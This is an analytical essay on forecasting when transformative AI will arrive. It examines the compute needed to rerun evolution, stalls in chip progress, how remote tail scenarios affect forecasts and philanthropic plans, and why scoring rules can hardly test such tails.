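Computing improved for decades without help from AI. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found operations per joule doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2000, a period that included both AI winters. Banks, scientists and gamers kept buying faster machines, and AI researchers later benefited from chips designed for graphics. Until recently, TSMC used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. If AI investment collapsed, these other customers would still pay for some progress.

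If AI progress stalled, chip buyers might not pay for enough growth in computing power. Since 2000, the energy efficiency of computing has doubled only every 2.7 years, and conventional chips are much closer to their limits than they were in 1980. A commenter on a critique of Cotra's hardware forecast estimated that the cost of an advanced chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One TSMC factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080.

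Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces far more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. Chipmakers could build smaller factories if money ran short, but they would lose economies of scale, and nobody knows how to make a small version of the most advanced lithography machines. The comparison with world output shows that part of the historical trend came from spending a growing share of the economy on chips. That share can't grow forever, but the comparison doesn't show when progress will stop.

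Chip prices could keep falling for a while even if the technology stopped improving, because manufacturers could spread their design costs over many more years of production and get better at making the same chip. *Transformative AI and Compute* splits the 144-fold improvement that Cotra thought possible over about twenty years into a factor of 18 from better chips and a factor of 8 from making and selling stable designs more cheaply. The factor of 8 would probably still be achievable if the technology stalled, but it is less than one order of magnitude.

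Governments might also keep spending after private investors gave up. A state that feared a rival's AI could spend 1% of GDP without expecting any revenue. This seems the best reason to expect large training runs to continue through a stall. But Cotra's spending cap already assumes something similar, and it still falls short by a factor of a million. Officials would also have to agree to fund an enormous brute-force search after many smaller ones had failed.

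Ordinary economic growth would also help, given enough time. An economy that grows 3% a year becomes ten times larger every 78 years. If a project always received 1% of it and the price of computation stayed at Cotra's minimum, the budget would cover the last six orders of magnitude after about 470 years. Conventional chips would still need more energy than the Earth receives from sunlight, so people would also need a new kind of computer or energy from space. Neither seems unlikely over five centuries. Such growth makes evolution-scale compute plausible in the distant future, but gives little reason to expect it by 2100.

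### Better algorithms and the length of the run

If better algorithms reduced the evolution requirement to 10^36 FLOP, the most that Cotra allowed, it would be within a factor of ten of what a trillion dollars might eventually buy. But her estimate of algorithmic progress relied on image recognition, which the tournament also asked about, and it is unclear whether such gains would make a simulation of evolution cheaper. The cost of running the simulation is roughly

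generations × animals per generation × seconds per life × FLOP per simulated second

Better neural networks could lower the last two terms, but they wouldn't necessarily change the number of generations or animals. Developers calculate how to adjust each parameter of an image network, whereas in natural selection mutations occur at random and only some survive. A better way to train image networks may therefore not reduce the number of mutations needed.

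Engineers could make the evolutionary search more efficient by using existing AI models to generate promising mutations, or by letting evolution choose only a brain's starting design and using ordinary training for the rest. Either could reduce the compute needed by many orders of magnitude. But in a stall, the existing models and training methods would already have failed to produce the missing ability, so they might also be poor at detecting the first steps towards it. To be confident of these reductions, a forecaster has to expect substantial progress in algorithms during a period when AI progress is assumed to have stalled.

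The run might also take decades, far longer than the nine months or so that Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile run today. In a simple model of the choice between starting and waiting for better machines, a project has to finish by time *T* and can't upgrade once it has started. If it starts at time *s* and the compute it can perform per year grows at a continuous rate *g*, it completes an amount proportional to

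(*T* − *s*) × e^(*gs*)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/*g* years. The best length is therefore nine months if capacity grows almost fourfold a year, but it would be about twenty years if capacity grew only 5% a year, as it might in a deep stall. A twenty-year run would perform 27 times as much computation as a nine-month run on the same machines, which makes up nearly one and a half of the missing orders of magnitude.

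A run lasting about 20 years would be hard to fund, because investors might not know for most of that time whether it was working. If such a run first became affordable in 2100, it also would not finish until about 2120, and the engineers might need more than one attempt.

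## How much do remote scenarios matter to a forecast and to a plan?

If rerunning evolution took 10^47 FLOP instead of 10^41, most forecasters' median date for transformative AI would not change. Readers who discussed Sempere's post on the compute needed to simulate an environment disagreed about whether this makes the estimate unimportant.

The evolution hypothesis has only 10% of the weight in Cotra's model, but Sempere found it particularly persuasive and thought it could convince people who doubted the rest of the report. It is much less persuasive if simulating the environment adds many orders of magnitude to the compute required.

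The commenter who had drawn up a computing budget for a simulated planet at first defended the estimate. Sempere objected that such a run might take far too long, and another reader pointed out that simulations of the world might improve more slowly than learning algorithms. The commenter then argued that none of this mattered much because nobody would ever get close to performing that much computation, so the speed of the approach "isn't really relevant except in very long-timelines scenarios". In this view, evolution's total is a loose upper limit on a distribution over orders of magnitude, and moving such a distant limit even further out would not change any decisions.

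Sempere replied that he wasn't trying to refute people who worry about AI. He said the argument from evolution had given sceptics a strong reason to put a substantial probability on an AI catastrophe this century, and losing it called for several small changes of mind. Another reader pointed out that Karnofsky had also emphasised that the figure was an upper bound.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the anchor barely affects timelines but objected to how the commenter had argued. The commenter had first claimed that the estimate was about right and then, when critics found problems with the defence, that it didn't matter. The commenter had also said that Cotra's spreadsheet already allows a different rate of algorithmic progress for each hypothesis. Shah answered with a toy model in which AGI arrives in the year 2022 + *N*. If its author publishes a forecast with *N* = 1,000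 and a critic shows that *N* should be 10, the author can't reply that users were always free to change *N*.

The commenter accepted much of this and had not realised that some people put a lot of probability on the evolution anchor and get a date by extrapolating falling computing prices for decades. For those people, the compute needed to simulate the environment could delay the date by decades or even centuries. The commenter thought they should stop using the anchor that way, but agreed that the rough budget would need closer checking if they kept doing so.

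It's hard to know how many people relied on the part of Cotra's report about evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which the report was the second most common basis for people's views on timelines, after their own reasoning. They suspect that most people took only rough estimates from the report. The survey also covered the report as a whole, not the part about evolution separately.

### Moving the anchor by six orders of magnitude

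Both sides can be right, because the effect of an error depends on how much probability the forecaster puts on other hypotheses. Two invented forecasters, D and E, each give a 90% chance of TAI by 2100 and reserve 10% for later dates or never. D puts 80% on hypotheses that need less compute than evolution used and 10% on the evolution anchor. E puts 30% on the lower-compute hypotheses and 60% on the anchor. Both spread the probability evenly over time, across the fifty years from 2027 for the lower-compute hypotheses and the thirty years from 2070 for the anchor.

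If the anchor is six orders of magnitude higher and effective compute doubles every year, growing by 0.3 orders of magnitude, the requirement is met 6/0.3 = 20 years later. If growth has slowed to 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, or 12%, the delay is 120 years.

| | D: chance by 2100 | D: median | E: chance by 2100 | E: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original anchor | 90% | 2058 | 90% | 2080 |
| 20-year delay | 83% | 2058 | 50% | 2100 |
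| 120-year delay | 80% | 2058 | 30% | 2200 |

D can lose at most the 10 percentage points that come from the anchor. D's median doesn't move, because the hypotheses that require less compute reach 50% before the anchor contributes anything. E started out as confident as D about this century but loses most of that confidence.

Cotra's model resembles D because the evolution hypothesis adds only about 5 percentage points to its estimated chance of TAI by 2100 and hardly affects its median. Her other assumptions matter far more to the near-term forecast. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the model's estimated chance of TAI by 2036 is 2% with her conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with her aggressive ones.

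A loose upper limit can still affect near-term dates if the forecaster uses it to decide how thinly to spread probability. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that TAI needs between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP and spreads it evenly over the fourteen orders of magnitude. Each order gets about 5.7 percentage points, so the first four together get about 23. If the upper end moves to 10^47, each order gets 4 points and the first four get 16. Sempere's objection therefore still partly applies to the commenter's way of using the anchor.

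But an even spread is hard to justify when the forecaster knows more than the two endpoints. An enormous search would probably succeed, but that is little reason to expect success from one ten orders of magnitude smaller. Forecasters should use evidence about current systems to decide how much probability to give the next few orders of magnitude. Cotra's own distribution is uneven but very wide. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that it gives non-negligible probability to requirements anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

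People like E have probably become rarer since 2022, because rapid progress has given sceptics more direct reasons to expect AI this century. Most of those who remain expect the current approach to fail, so they have the most reason to doubt that anyone will keep paying for more computation.

### Preparing for early and late arrival

Plans depend on how probable each scenario is, how much anyone can do about it, and how long the work takes to produce results.

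Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for it. He believes people who already work on AI risks are doing this, and that some may have moved from hedging to betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, since nobody has a full picture of what everyone is working on.

Planning only for the most likely date would be a mistake, because transformative AI could arrive earlier or later. In his essay for Forethought, Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms. In that forecast, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

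Ord also wants people to keep doing work that takes years to mature, such as training researchers or founding organisations. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book loses about a fifth of its expected value. According to the summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, even a 50% loss would be easy to accept if the slow project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

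A multiplier that large needs its own evidence. One of Ord's examples is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. But most new organisations don't grow like that, and people tend to remember the ones that do.

Slow projects often need a much smaller multiplier. Suppose a project is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it finishes, and compare it with one that pays off immediately. Here is how much more impact it needs on Ord's forecast, and how much more it would need if he ruled out waits of over a century and scaled up the rest:

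| Time to pay off | Chance that AI has not arrived | Impact needed to break even | The same, without waits of over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 1.25 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 years | 50% | 2 times | 2.25 times |
| 30 years | About 36% | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |

The thirty-year row assumes a constant yearly chance of AI arriving between Ord's median of 2038 and the far end of his 80% interval. The last column shows that the case for slow work depends mainly on a good chance that AI takes ten or twenty years, and hardly at all on the remote tail. People can easily accept that chance without any interest in evolution-scale compute.

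People sometimes object to slow projects because they might regret them. Someone who spends five years on work that AI suddenly makes obsolete may feel foolish, but the choice could still have been the best one on the evidence at the time. Ord argues that society should divide the work so that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, while each person can specialise in the one where they have the most to offer.

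A longer wait also changes which plans make sense. By 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, a large Chinese chip industry and strong public feeling about unemployment. Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should put less effort into plans that depend on today's politicians and companies, and be more open to ideas that would fail at present. This advice is useful for a wait of ten years, but over three centuries almost any detailed plan about AI would go out of date. The remote scenarios are therefore mainly a reason to favour things that keep their value in many circumstances.

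### Saving money for later generations

Sempere suggested that his criticism should make people slightly more supportive of patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give away much later, and slightly less confident that this century is the most important one. Patient philanthropy makes most sense if transformative AI doesn't arrive soon.

He expected these changes to be small. Someone who tracked their timelines in a spreadsheet and put little weight on evolution might change their views by 0.1%. Someone who favoured Cotra's forecast over others such as Davidson's, and who now moved all of the weight on evolution to much later dates, might change theirs by 10%. He also said people might look harder for arguments for early dates than for late ones, but he didn't quantify this.

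Another reader objected that a later date doesn't automatically make saving better than spending. The reader cited Owen Cotton-Barratt, who separates the timing of the most important period from the choice to spend or save. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, may disagree about whether that period is now or much later, but the choice depends on what opportunities are available. Cotton-Barratt guessed that both groups should currently spend. Sempere accepted the point. The effects of money spent on starting a research field can also grow over decades, so an investment fund isn't the only way to help people who live much later.

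An invented example shows when the remote scenario would change a donor's decision. Suppose there's a 20% chance that AI arrives before 2032, a 65% chance that it arrives between then and 2100, and a 15% chance that it arrives later or never. The donor can support quick safeguards, a new research field, a cause unrelated to AI, or a fund that pays out only if AI hasn't arrived by 2100. The last two columns give the expected value of a donation, first with the remote scenario at 15%, then with it at 5% and the other 10 points added to the middle period.

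| | Before 2032 | 2032–2099 | 2100 or later, or never | Expected value, tail at 15% | Expected value, tail at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick safeguards | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3.30 | 3.50 |
| New research field | 0 | 8 | 1 | 5.35 | 6.05 |
| Unrelated cause | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Fund that waits until 2100 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 5.55 | 1.85 |

The research field is a better choice than the quick safeguards with either tail, so someone choosing only between these two can ignore the remote scenarios. The chance of early arrival matters much more to that decision. With the tail at 15%, the quick safeguards would be the better choice if the chance of early arrival rose from 20% to more than about 33%.

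The tail does matter to someone choosing between AI and an unrelated cause. At 5%, the research field is the best option in the table, but at 15% it falls slightly behind the unrelated cause. Sempere had this kind of small change in mind, and it affects the choice only because the values are so close.

The fund's value depends most on the tail, but it is also very sensitive to other assumptions. The 37 is what one unit of money becomes after 74 years at a 5% return above inflation. At 3% it becomes only 9, which makes the fund the worst option even with a 15% chance of the tail. A 0.5% yearly chance of losing everything to fraud, war or confiscation lowers the 37 to about 26, and the fund would then be worth 3.8. If its managers could also spend the money earlier when AI seemed close, and that was worth 3 in the middle scenario, the total would rise to about 5.8.

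None of the first three options depends on whether a wait beyond 2100 ends in 2150 or 2800, so the commenter was right that the exact year of such a remote date is irrelevant to most decisions. The total probability of a very long wait matters for a few decisions, especially choices between AI and other causes.

### What forecasters could report

Ord warns that most readers treat a single named year as a deadline and may dismiss the forecaster once that year passes. He suggests describing a broad forecast roughly as an intelligent policymaker would after hearing it explained. For Kokotajlo's forecast, this would be something like "it could be next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance of falling outside even that range".

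A range like this still doesn't show why it includes late dates. A more informative forecast might give TAI an 85% chance of arriving by 2100, with an overall median of 2045 and a median of 2041 if it arrives this century. The forecaster could then divide the remaining 15 percentage points into 8 for a technical stall, 4 for a deliberate halt, 1 for the collapse of civilisation and 2 for reasons nobody has thought of. Those last 2 points are the residual probability. The forecaster doesn't need to attach a date or an amount of compute to them, and doing so would suggest knowledge the forecaster doesn't have.

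Stating both medians keeps readers from mistaking the one that assumes arrival this century for the overall forecast. Separating the causes lets readers revise only the probabilities that new evidence affects. If governments abandoned a treaty that restricted AI development, the 4 points for a halt should fall, but the 8 points for a stall should stay about the same.

The kind of halt matters too. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development is expected to resume, from a moratorium, which lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. During a moratorium, computing power could accumulate and leave many developers just below the permitted limit, ready to race ahead when it ends. The ban could instead come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment. AI might therefore arrive very soon after one halt ends and long after another.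 The end of a technical stall depends on somebody finding what was missing.

### Why scoring can hardly test the tail

A scoring rule measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 20% to an event that didn't happen scores 0.04, and one who gave 2% scores 0.0004.

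This works well for weather forecasts because every day provides another result. TAI arrives at most once, and a forecast of "not before 2100" can't be confirmed until 2100. If TAI arrives in 2035, both forecasters will have been right that it was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but the one who gave a long wait 20% may still have judged the evidence available in 2026 better.

Questions that resolve earlier often don't help in judging forecasts about remote scenarios. Forecasters A and B in the table of three forecasts at the beginning gave identical probabilities for the 2030s and 2040s, although A put 4% on AI not arriving this century and B put 35%. Every scoring rule would score them equally on whether AI had arrived by any date up to 2050. If it still hadn't arrived by 2060, the evidence would favour B by only 4 to 3. By 2100 the ratio would be almost 9 to 1, but few people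 forecasting today would be alive then.

Small probabilities are hard to check even when questions resolve quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 2% chance each. We'd need roughly 400 independent questions before the evidence on whether the right figure was 2% or 4% reached 20 to 1 on average. There aren't 400 technologies comparable to AGI, and a forecaster who does well on short-term questions about benchmarks may not do well at predicting how long a stall would last.

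The best available substitute is for forecasters to say in advance what evidence would move the tail. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance to a long technical stall. They also predict whether, by 2030, AI systems will be able to learn an unfamiliar office job within a few weeks, and give this a 60% chance if there is no stall and a 5% chance if there is one. If systems can do this by 2030, the probability of a stall should fall to about 1%. If they can't, it should rise to about 30%, since

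(0.15 × 0.95) / (0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.40) ≈ 0.30

Other people can score the 2030 prediction and check whether the forecaster makes the promised change. They can also argue about the 60% and the 5% before anyone knows the result and can adjust the numbers to suit it. Failure to learn the job by 2030 would still be weak evidence about whether the stall would last thirty years or three hundred.
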